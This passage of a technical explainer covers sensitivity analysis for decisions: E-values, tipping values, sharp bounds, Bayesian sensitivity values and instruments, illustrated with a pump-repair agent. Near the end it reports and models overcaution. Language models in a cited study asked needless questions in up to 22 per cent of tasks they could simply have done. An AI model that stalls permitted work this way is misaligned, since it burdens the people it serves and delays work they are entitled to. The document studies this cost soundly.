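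Jin and colleagues calibrate Lambda in a similar way, using a method that Hsu and Small proposed in 2013. They leave out each covariate in turn and measure how much the estimated odds of treatment change. Suppose a newer pump has odds of 1.5 of getting repair A according to the full records, but odds of 1 if the analyst ignores its age. A hidden trait with as much influence as age could then shift the odds by a factor of 1.5. This exceeds 1.33, the tipping value of Lambda for success rates of 0.70 and 0.60, so such a trait could overturn the finding.

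In the Darfur study, Cinelli and Hazlett use gender as the benchmark. A hidden confounder as strong as gender would explain about 0.9 per cent of the leftover variance in injury and 12.5 per cent in attitudes. Both are below the robustness value of 13.9 per cent, so this confounder could not reduce the estimated effect to zero. It would lower the estimate from 0.097 to 0.075, according to the bias formula. A confounder three times as strong would explain about 3 per cent of the leftover variance in injury and 37 per cent in attitudes, and would still leave an estimate of 0.030.

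The procedure assumes that hidden confounders are no stronger than the recorded covariates, and Ding knows of no formal justification for it. If the kidney-stone records had included only age and sex, the benchmarks might have looked reassuring even though stone size was enough to reverse the finding.

The benchmarks can also mislead. VanderWeele and Mathur note that a covariate's association with the outcome varies between populations and depends on which other covariates the analyst adjusts for. If the records include both education and income, leaving out income may barely change the estimate, because education partly stands in for it. A hidden variable without such a stand-in could bias the estimate more. Cinelli and Hazlett add that a hidden confounder can distort the measured association between a recorded covariate and the outcome, so they developed formal bounds to replace informal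 comparisons.

VanderWeele and Mathur recommend that researchers name the confounders they have in mind and look for earlier studies that measured them. They also suggest listing each outcome's three strongest associations with covariates next to the E-values.

A randomised experiment is a better yardstick. In the job-training data that Jin and colleagues used, eligibility for training was assigned at random, but people then chose whether to take part. The random assignment gives separate limits on the effect of training, which hold even if hidden traits influenced who took part. Jin and colleagues chose the smallest Lambda at which their own lower limit was no higher than the one from the experiment.

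Some researchers measure the bias directly instead of describing a confounder. *An application of the Causal Roadmap in two safety monitoring case studies* reports a "G-value" of 0.027, meaning that a bias of 0.027 in the difference between two risks, from any source, would cancel the finding. Of the causal measures, the G-value is the most similar to the pump's 0.05. The analyst can compare the G-value with how much the estimate changed after adjusting for the measured confounders, or with results for negative controls, which are outcomes that the treatment cannot affect. Any apparent effect on those outcomes must be bias.

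### The bias that disagreement implies

Zou and Ding (2026), in *Bias-aware meta-analysis*, use the differences between the results of studies that address the same question to calculate a minimum bias to compare with the tipping value. A meta-analysis combines the estimates from several studies, giving more weight to the more precise ones. Zou and Ding assume that each study's estimate may have an unknown bias of up to b times a typical study's standard error, and they calculate two values of b.

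The maximum bias for significance is the value at which the confidence interval for the combined estimate first includes zero. The minimum bias for compatibility is the smallest value at which bias and chance together could plausibly explain why the studies disagree. With many studies, they are approximately:

maximum = size of the combined estimate / typical standard error

minimum = spread between studies / typical standard error

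The spread is the estimated standard deviation between studies after allowing for chance. If the minimum is larger than the maximum, any bias large enough to explain the disagreements is also large enough to overturn the finding, so Zou and Ding treat the result as null.

They apply the method to trials of two kinds of treatment for depression, in which a negative change means improvement:

| | Traditional antidepressants | Psychedelic-assisted therapy |
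|---|---|---|
| Number of trials | 15 | 8 |
| Combined change in depression score | −13.1 points | −11.3 points |
| Minimum bias for compatibility | 3.358 (2.1 points) | 0.270 (0.5 points) |
| Maximum bias for significance | 20.475 (12.8 points) | 5.671 (10.2 points) |

Both findings would hold under much more bias than the disagreements imply. In points on the depression scale, the two maximums are 12.8 and 10.2. Before that conversion, the antidepressant result looks nearly four times as robust as the other, mostly because its trials were more precise, which makes the unit smaller.

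Zou and Ding also check how far each trial's estimate is from the combined estimate, and find that every difference is below the maximum. But this check cannot detect a bias that all the trials share. The trials measure change since the start of treatment, and some patients would have improved without treatment. If this adds a similar amount to the apparent benefit in every trial, the estimates will be close together even though they all overstate the benefit.

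### Comparing a tipping value with an agent's past errors

Zou and Ding suggest calibrating the maximum bias by looking at the biases of earlier, related studies. By analogy, an operator could compare an agent's tipping value with its prediction errors in similar past cases, though this is not an established method.

A single repair either works or fails, so it cannot show whether a prediction of 0.70 was right. The operator needs a large group of past repairs for which the agent predicted about 0.70. If 620 out of 1,000 worked, the predictions were too high by 0.08. The typical chance error in a success rate measured from 1,000 repairs is 0.015. With only 100 repairs it is 0.05, which is as large as the tipping value.

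Assume that the pump agent's predictions have typically been off by 0.08. This is more than the tipping value of 0.05, so an error of the usual size could reverse the choice. Whether it does depends on how the errors in the two predictions combine:

| Errors in the predictions of 0.70 and 0.60 | True rate for repair A | True rate for repair B | Better repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0.08 too high | 0.62 | 0.52 | A, by 0.10 |
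| A 0.08 too high, B correct | 0.62 | 0.60 | A, by 0.02 |
| A 0.08 too high, B 0.08 too low | 0.62 | 0.68 | B, by 0.06 |

The operator can turn the comparison into a rough probability. Suppose the errors are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.08. The error in the preference gap then has a standard deviation of 0.08 × √2 = 0.113, and the chance that repair B is really better is about 19 per cent. To reduce that chance to 5 per cent, the tipping value would have to be about 0.093. But if the two errors have a correlation of 0.8, perhaps because the agent misjudges the pump's condition in both predictions, the chance is only about 2 per cent. Operators should therefore record errors in the predicted gap as well as in the separate predictions.

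Repair A is still more likely to be better even when a past error is larger than the tipping value, so such an error is not a reason to choose repair B. It may be a reason to investigate first, if that takes few resources. With independent errors, learning the true success rates before choosing would raise expected utility by about 0.012, so a test would not be worthwhile if running it lowered utility by more than that.

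Disagreement between answers can reveal a minimum error here too. Suppose the operator asks the agent about repair A in three wordings and gets answers of 0.70, 0.64 and 0.58. Whatever the true rate is, at least one answer must be wrong by 0.06 or more, which exceeds the tipping value. All three answers could still have been wrong if they had agreed.

### Where past errors mislead

The comparison works only if the new case resembles the old ones. If the pump is a new design, the agent's record comes from different pumps, and its error on this one could be any size. The medical AI described earlier had a perfect training record, so any positive tipping value would look safe compared with it, even though the AI's predictions for the new patients could be badly wrong.

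Deciding which cases are similar also takes judgement. Suppose two thirds of past repairs were on new pumps, where the average error was 0.02, and the rest were on old pumps, where it was 0.20. The overall average of 0.08 describes neither group. The tipping value of 0.05 is well above the average error for new pumps but only a quarter of the average error for old ones. Dividing the records into narrower groups makes the cases more alike but leaves fewer in each, so chance has more effect on the measured error.

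The records also cover only the repair that the agent chose, so the operator never learns whether repair B would have worked on a pump that got repair A. Agents also tend to choose actions whose value they overestimate, so the average error across all predictions will be smaller than the error for the chosen action. An operator could avoid both problems by assigning some repairs at random, but this would sometimes mean using the worse repair.

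Records of past repairs may not include rare disasters. If repair A bursts the pipe 5 times in 1,000, there is a 61 per cent chance that 100 past uses of repair A include no bursts. Records also go out of date when a developer updates the agent, because the new version may make different mistakes.

### Asking language models to interpret E-values

An agent built on a language model might be able to calculate and interpret a tipping value itself. *Using large language models for sensitivity analysis in causal inference* tested related skills in ChatGPT-5 mini, Claude 4.5 Opus, DeepSeek V3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have since replaced. The researchers gave the models the exposures, outcomes, measured confounders and estimated effects from four published health studies, but not the E-value formula.

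ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini reproduced all 11 published E-values, while DeepSeek's answers differed by −0.01 to 0.23. The first three were also more accurate than the formula printed in the paper, which omits the step of inverting risk ratios below 1. For a risk ratio of 0.94, that formula gives 1.18 instead of the correct 1.32.

The models also had to say whether unmeasured confounding was "unlikely", "possibly" or "highly likely" to explain each finding. The table shows five of the 11 results:

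| Finding | E-value | ChatGPT | Claude | DeepSeek | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial pollutants and high blood pressure | 4.25 | Unlikely | Unlikely | Possibly | Unlikely |
| Smoking and lung scarring | 3.69 | Unlikely | Unlikely | Possibly | Possibly |
| Smoking in the household and lung scarring | 1.83 | Possibly | Possibly | Possibly | Possibly |
| Weight loss and back pain | 1.32 | Possibly | Highly likely | Possibly | Possibly |
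| An Alzheimer's drug and survival | 1.32 | Highly likely | Highly likely | Possibly | Highly likely |

The researchers judged the verdicts of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini appropriate because the verdicts broadly followed the size of the E-values. A program that sorted E-values into three bands would also pass that test, but VanderWeele and Mathur reject fixed cut-offs because the same value can mean different things in different studies. ChatGPT and Gemini gave different verdicts on the two findings with an E-value of 1.32. They may have been responding sensibly to the context or just being inconsistent, and the test can't show which because nobody knows how much confounding the original studies contained.

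All four models suggested plausible confounders, such as exposure to dust at work in the smoking study. Calibration requires estimates of how strongly those confounders were associated with the exposure and the outcome, but the researchers did not ask the models for these. If an agent judges its own tipping value, its estimate of how likely it is to be wrong could also contain the same mistakes as its predictions. An operator can avoid relying on the agent's judgement by comparing past predictions with what happened.

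## When the measures are too cautious and when they are not cautious enough

A tipping value that is too low makes a sound choice look fragile. This can happen because the calculation allows possibilities that its own assumptions rule out, because the worst case it finds is very unlikely, or because the calculation ignores something the analyst knows. A tipping value that is too high hides a danger. Both errors lead to worse decisions when an agent acts on its own score.

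### Bounds wider than their assumptions

A range is sharp if it contains every value that the data and the assumptions allow, and no others. Dorn and Guo (2021) explain in *Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Inverse Propensity Weighting via Quantile Balancing* that if a range isn't sharp and includes zero at a small Lambda, the finding may be fragile or the method may be too conservative, and even with a very large sample, we can't tell which.

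They examined a popular method for the marginal sensitivity model and found that it could be too cautious by any amount. In their example, half the people at every value of a recorded covariate receive a treatment. With a Lambda of 2, the sharp range for the average outcome under treatment extends 0.27 either side of the estimate. The older method's range is at least √(σ² + 1) times as wide, where σ is the standard deviation of the covariate, so with a σ of 3 it is more than three times as wide. Like Kallus and Zhou's method, it is too cautious because its worst case doesn't have to match the actual number of people with each covariate value.

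The same fault can affect the pump agent's records. Suppose they cover equal numbers of new and old pumps, and half the pumps of each age got each repair:

| | Success of repair A | Success of repair B |
|---|---|---|
| New pumps | 95 per cent | 85 per cent |
| Old pumps | 45 per cent | 35 per cent |
| All pumps | 70 per cent | 60 per cent |

If the weights only have to add up correctly across all pumps, the tipping value of Lambda is 1.33, as in the earlier comparison of two treatments. Requiring them to add up correctly for each age raises it to 1.5, because weight can no longer be shifted between new and old pumps to produce the worst case. Hidden bias can change the answer less when the recorded covariates predict the outcome better.

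Dorn and Guo also compared the methods on survey data from 668 American craftsmen and labourers. Union members' log wages were 0.23 higher, but critics suspected that skilled workers were more likely to get union jobs and also to earn high wages. With a Lambda of 2, the older method's confidence interval included zero and the sharper method's did not, so only the sharper method still supported a union effect on wages. For comparison, living in the South was the only recorded covariate that could double or halve anyone's odds of union membership. In the earlier sepsis simulation, a better bound likewise raised the tipping value from 1.75 to 5.6.

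Sharper methods have to estimate more from the data. Dorn and Guo's method estimates a quantile of the outcome for each kind of person, and they prove that in large samples a poor estimate makes the range too wide, not too narrow. In simulations with 500 observations, however, 90 per cent confidence intervals from one version covered the true range only 85 per cent of the time, whereas the older method's intervals always covered it. *Variance-based sensitivity analysis for weighting estimators result in more informative bounds* (2022) argues that the method does not handle discrete outcomes, such as success or failure. Later work extends sharp bounds to other settings, including treatments that change over time (*Sensitivity analysis for incremental effects*, 2026).

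A sharp range, meaning one that can't be narrowed without a stronger assumption, can still be very wide. *Simple Yet Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Any Contrast Under Unmeasured Confounding* (Peña, 2024) analyses a study in which 49 per cent of pregnant women with low vitamin D had urinary incontinence, compared with 38 per cent of the others. If the risk in every hidden subgroup is assumed to lie between 29 and 62 per cent, the sharp range for the effect runs from −0.10 to 0.23.

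### Worst cases that are possible but unlikely

Lambda limits the bias for every person, so the most extreme case determines how large Lambda must be. *Sensitivity analysis under the f-sensitivity models* (Jin, Ren and Zhou, 2022) gives the example of a normally distributed hidden trait, where the odds of treatment rise exponentially with the trait. Most people's odds are close to average, but a few have odds so extreme that no finite Lambda covers everyone.

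The f-sensitivity model limits the average bias instead. For each person, it uses the ratio of the odds of treatment given the recorded covariates to the odds once the confounder is also known. A function f turns this ratio into a penalty, which is zero when the ratio is 1. Among treated people with the same recorded covariates, the average penalty must be no more than a limit ρ. The same limit applies to untreated people, with the ratio inverted. One choice of f gives the total variation distance and another gives the KL divergence.

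Jin, Ren and Zhou prove that ρ then also limits how far the unseen outcomes can differ from the recorded ones. For treatments A and B, the unseen outcomes are how the patients on B would have done on A, and the reverse. The treatments tie if A would have cured 60 per cent of the patients who got B, and B would have cured 70 per cent of those who got A. The unseen half of the outcomes then differs from the recorded half by a total variation distance of 0.10. This difference changes each overall average by 0.05, which matches the pump's tipping value.

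Now suppose that 2 per cent of the patients had an unrecorded condition that cut their odds of getting treatment A to a twentieth of the average, and that nothing else was confounded. Whatever happened to these patients, A's true lead would be at least 0.076. The three measures treat this confounder very differently:

| Limit on hidden bias | Tipping value | Strength of this confounder | Could bias this strong reverse the ranking? |
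|---|---|---|---|
| Lambda | 1.33 | 20 | Yes |
| Average, as KL divergence | 0.022 nats | 0.079 nats | Yes |
| Average, as total variation | 0.10 | 0.036 | No |

Averaging therefore helps only if the penalty is suitable. KL divergence still gives heavy weight to a rare but severe bias, and the analyst has to decide whether that is appropriate before seeing the result.

Dhawan and colleagues take a different approach, which is to ask how likely each alternative is. Their worst-case score, an extension of the s-value, uses only the nearest alternative that reverses the decision. Their Bayesian Sensitivity Value (BSV) averages the score over all the reversing alternatives, weighted by a prior, which is a probability distribution chosen before the analysis:

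BSV = average of e^(−distance) among the alternatives that reverse the decision

In their study of two diabetes drugs, the nearest reversing population contained many patients with low blood sugar and high weight. That combination is uncommon among diabetes patients in a national health survey, where low blood sugar usually goes with low weight. They therefore built a prior from hospital records and compared it with one that treated all populations as equally likely:

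| What can change | Worst-case score | BSV, equal prior | Chance of reversal, equal prior | BSV, hospital prior | Chance of reversal, hospital prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.52 | 0.30 | 58% | 0.14 | 99% |
| Blood sugar and weight | 0.66 | 0.29 | 49% | 0.09 | 100% |

Almost every population drawn from the hospital prior reversed the finding, so the fall from 0.66 to 0.09 does not mean that the finding was safer than the worst case suggested. The BSV is low because those populations are far from the one in the study, whose data came from Reddit posts.

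The BSV is more useful than the worst-case score for ranking groups of covariates. In a simulation with eight yes-or-no covariates, the worst-case score approached its maximum of 1 for every group as the groups grew, so it could not show which group mattered most. The BSV still distinguished between them. The two rankings were uncorrelated or opposed, so an analyst deciding where to collect more data could reach contradictory conclusions depending on the measure used.

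### From a threshold to a probability

*A Bayesian Reinterpretation of Cornfield-Type Sensitivity Analysis* puts a prior on hidden confounding, which it assumes multiplies the true risk ratio by an unknown bias factor of at least 1. Under its main prior, small factors are common and factors above 2 or 3 are increasingly unlikely. It then calculates the probability that the bias exceeds Cornfield's threshold. For 11 published associations, this probability ranged from about 0.4 per cent, for one with an E-value of 4.25, to more than 50 per cent, for some with E-values near 1.3.

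The paper mistakenly sets the threshold too high. A bias factor equal to the observed risk ratio is enough to explain away a finding, but the paper requires the bias factor to reach the E-value, which is larger. An E-value of 4.25 corresponds to a risk ratio of 2.41. Under the main prior alone, the chance of a bias factor above 4.25 is 0.4 per cent, while the chance of one above 2.41 is 8 per cent.

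The result also depends heavily on the prior. Halving the prior's spread changes the 8 per cent to 0.04 per cent, and doubling it changes the figure to 38 per cent. The data can't show which spread is right, because a strong true effect with little bias and a weak effect with a lot of bias produce the same records. *Amortizing Causal Sensitivity Analysis via Prior Data-Fitted Networks* (Javurek, Frauen and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about any probability distribution within the bounds. Its neural network is trained to predict only the two ends of the range, because the data contain no information about where the true effect lies between them.

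Dhawan and colleagues could use hospital records as a prior for patients' characteristics, but had to invent one for hidden confounding. They warn that someone could choose a prior to make a decision look more robust than it is, and recommend reporting the worst case as well.

### Using what the analyst knows

Causal knowledge can narrow a range without a prior. An instrument is a variable that influences which treatment people receive but is otherwise unconnected with the outcome. In *Sharp Instrumental Variable Bounds under The Marginal Sensitivity Model*, Olivas-Martinez and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2026) imagine a trial that randomly assigns half its patients to a treatment. 70 per cent of the patients assigned to the treatment take it, and so do 30 per cent of the others.

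Random assignment means that if everyone took the treatment, the success rate would be the same in both groups. With a Lambda of 1.6, this rate must be at least 0.33 according to the data from one group and at least 0.53 according to the other. Both limits apply to the same rate, so it must be at least 0.53. An analyst who ignored the instrument would average the two limits.

| | Without the instrument | With the instrument |
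|---|---|---|
| Effect at a Lambda of 1.6 | −0.047 to 0.321 | 0.131 to 0.293 |
| Tipping value of Lambda | About 1.43 | 3.20 |

The instrument also shows that some hidden confounding must exist, because no Lambda below 1.375 fits the data. The tipping value calculated without the instrument is barely above this minimum, so the finding would look very fragile, but when the instrument is used, it takes much stronger confounding to overturn the finding. A repair firm could create an instrument by recommending one of the two repairs at random and letting technicians overrule the recommendation.

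*A General Approach for Assessing Sensitivity to Violations of Causal Assumptions* (Duarte, 2026) generalises this use of causal knowledge. The analyst draws a diagram of which variables influence which, marks the assumption in doubt and keeps the others. The sensitivity parameter is the largest share of the population for whom the doubtful assumption may fail, which is easier to picture than an odds ratio. In the comparison of treatments A and B, the tipping value is about 7 per cent. Suppose 14 of the 200 patients would not have recovered on either treatment, and doctors gave all 14 of them B. B's success rate among its other patients would then be 60 out of 86, or 70 per cent, the same as A's.

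An analyst may also know something about where errors can occur. Namkoong (2026), in *Local Sensitivity Under Transport Restrictions*, calculates how fast an estimate changes as the data shift slightly in the most harmful permitted way. For hidden confounding, the most harmful shift is concentrated on the kinds of cases that rarely received the treatment. Suppose new and old pumps are equally common, 90 per cent of the new ones and 10 per cent of the old ones got repair A, and the outcome is the amount of water pumped. If an engineer knows that any hidden bias affects both ages equally, the estimate's sensitivity falls by 40 per cent. The method covers only small shifts in continuous quantities, so it would not work for an outcome recorded as success or failure.

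### When a high tipping value is misleading

Each of these restrictions can also exclude the truth. In the imaginary trial, patients assigned to the treatment might get extra visits from a nurse. If the visits alone raised the success rate by 13 percentage points, the lower limit of 0.131 would fall to zero. The tipping value of 3.20 doesn't account for this effect, because it measures only how strong the confounding would have to be if the instrument were valid. Sensitivity measures likewise don't account for the burst pipe that the pump agent's model left out.

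Biases that are harmless separately can overturn a choice together. The pump agent's tipping values are 0.05 for errors in probability and 0.10 for an overlooked cost of repair A, but the repairs also tie if each probability is wrong by 0.025 and the overlooked cost is 0.05. Two separate analyses would each report an error only half as large as its tipping value. For an error of e in each probability and an overlooked cost of c, the choice is safe only while:

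2e + c < 0.10

Analysts often test one assumption at a time to keep the calculation manageable. In the diabetes study, no change in blood sugar alone could reverse the finding, so its worst-case score was zero. The score for weight alone was 0.52, but it rose to 0.66 when blood sugar could change as well. Duarte's method can relax several assumptions at once, each with its own limit. This gives a set of combinations that would overturn the finding, which is harder to report than a single number but shows how the biases interact.

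Leaving out chance error can be just as misleading. The comparison of 70 recoveries in 100 with 60 in 100 has a tipping value of 1.33 if we ignore chance. But the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from about −0.03 to 0.23, which includes zero, so the result could be due to chance even with no hidden bias. In the union study, the older method's range at a Lambda of 2 just excluded zero, but it included zero once Dorn and Guo allowed for chance error. The tipping value is also an estimate, and Duarte provides a lower confidence limit for it.

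### What a cautious score costs an agent

An agent could ask a person for help whenever its tipping value is low, but asking too often is already a problem for language models. In *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave several models 4,320 tasks, such as choosing an apartment for a group or scheduling a meeting. Information was missing or requirements conflicted, but in half the tasks the model still had enough information to act. For example, a model doesn't need to ask about an unknown preference if the same apartment is best whatever the answer.

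| Model | Errors when it should have acted | Errors when it should have asked or proposed a change |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra | 303 of 2,160 (14.0%) | 18 of 2,160 (0.8%) |
| Claude-5-Sonnet | 468 of 2,160 (21.7%) | 83 of 2,160 (3.8%) |

Part of this caution came from the instructions. On a separate set of paired tasks, GPT-6-Astra got both decisions right in 77 per cent of pairs with the original instructions, and in 98 per cent when the researchers spelled out what an answer had to contain. An operator should check the prompt before blaming an agent's judgement.

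The rule behind this test is to act if one action is acceptable in every possible case. It covers uncertain goals as well as uncertain preferences, but it doesn't account for the probability of each case or the burden of asking. An agent that followed it strictly would have to ask about any possibility that changed the best action, however unlikely.

A small example compares the losses from too much and too little caution. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 repair decisions, divided equally among preference gaps of 0.02, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.40, so the tipping values are 0.01, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20. As before, its prediction errors are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 0.08. The agent can ask an engineer, who always identifies the better repair, but each question subtracts 0.015 from the value of the outcome, on a scale where a working pump is worth 1. A question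 is needless if the agent's original choice was right.

| When the agent asks | Questions | Needless questions | Wrong repairs | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 0 | 164 | 12.3 |
| Tipping value below 0.02 | 250 | 143 | 57 | 7.1 |
| Tipping value below 0.08 | 500 | 345 | 10 | 7.9 |
| Tipping value below 0.15 | 750 | 586 | 0 | 11.3 |
| Always | 1,000 | 836 | 0 | 15.0 |

The total loss is the utility lost by asking questions plus the utility lost through wrong repairs. Asking whenever the tipping value is below the typical error of 0.08 loses slightly more here than asking only about the closest decisions. It prevents 47 more wrong repairs, but most of them would have done little harm, and it adds about 200 needless questions.

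The best threshold for asking a question depends on the stakes. If a working pump is worth 10 and the penalty for each question is still 0.015, a threshold of 0.02 gives a total loss of 37.4, while a threshold of 0.15 gives 11.3, the lowest of the five rules. The agent's predictions and tipping values do not change with the stakes, so no fixed threshold can suit every decision.

A loose bound makes the agent ask too many questions. Suppose the analyst's method reports only half of each true tipping value, and the agent asks whenever the reported value is below 0.08. It would then also ask about the decisions with a gap of 0.20, adding 250 questions to prevent about 10 wrong repairs. The total cost would rise from 7.9 to 11.3.

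False reassurance can cost more. Suppose the pumps are a new design and the agent's errors are twice as large as estimated from its records. Its tipping values would stay the same, but asking only below 0.02, the lowest-cost rule in the table, would cost 22.7 instead of 7.1. Asking below 0.15 would cost 12.1, only slightly more than before.
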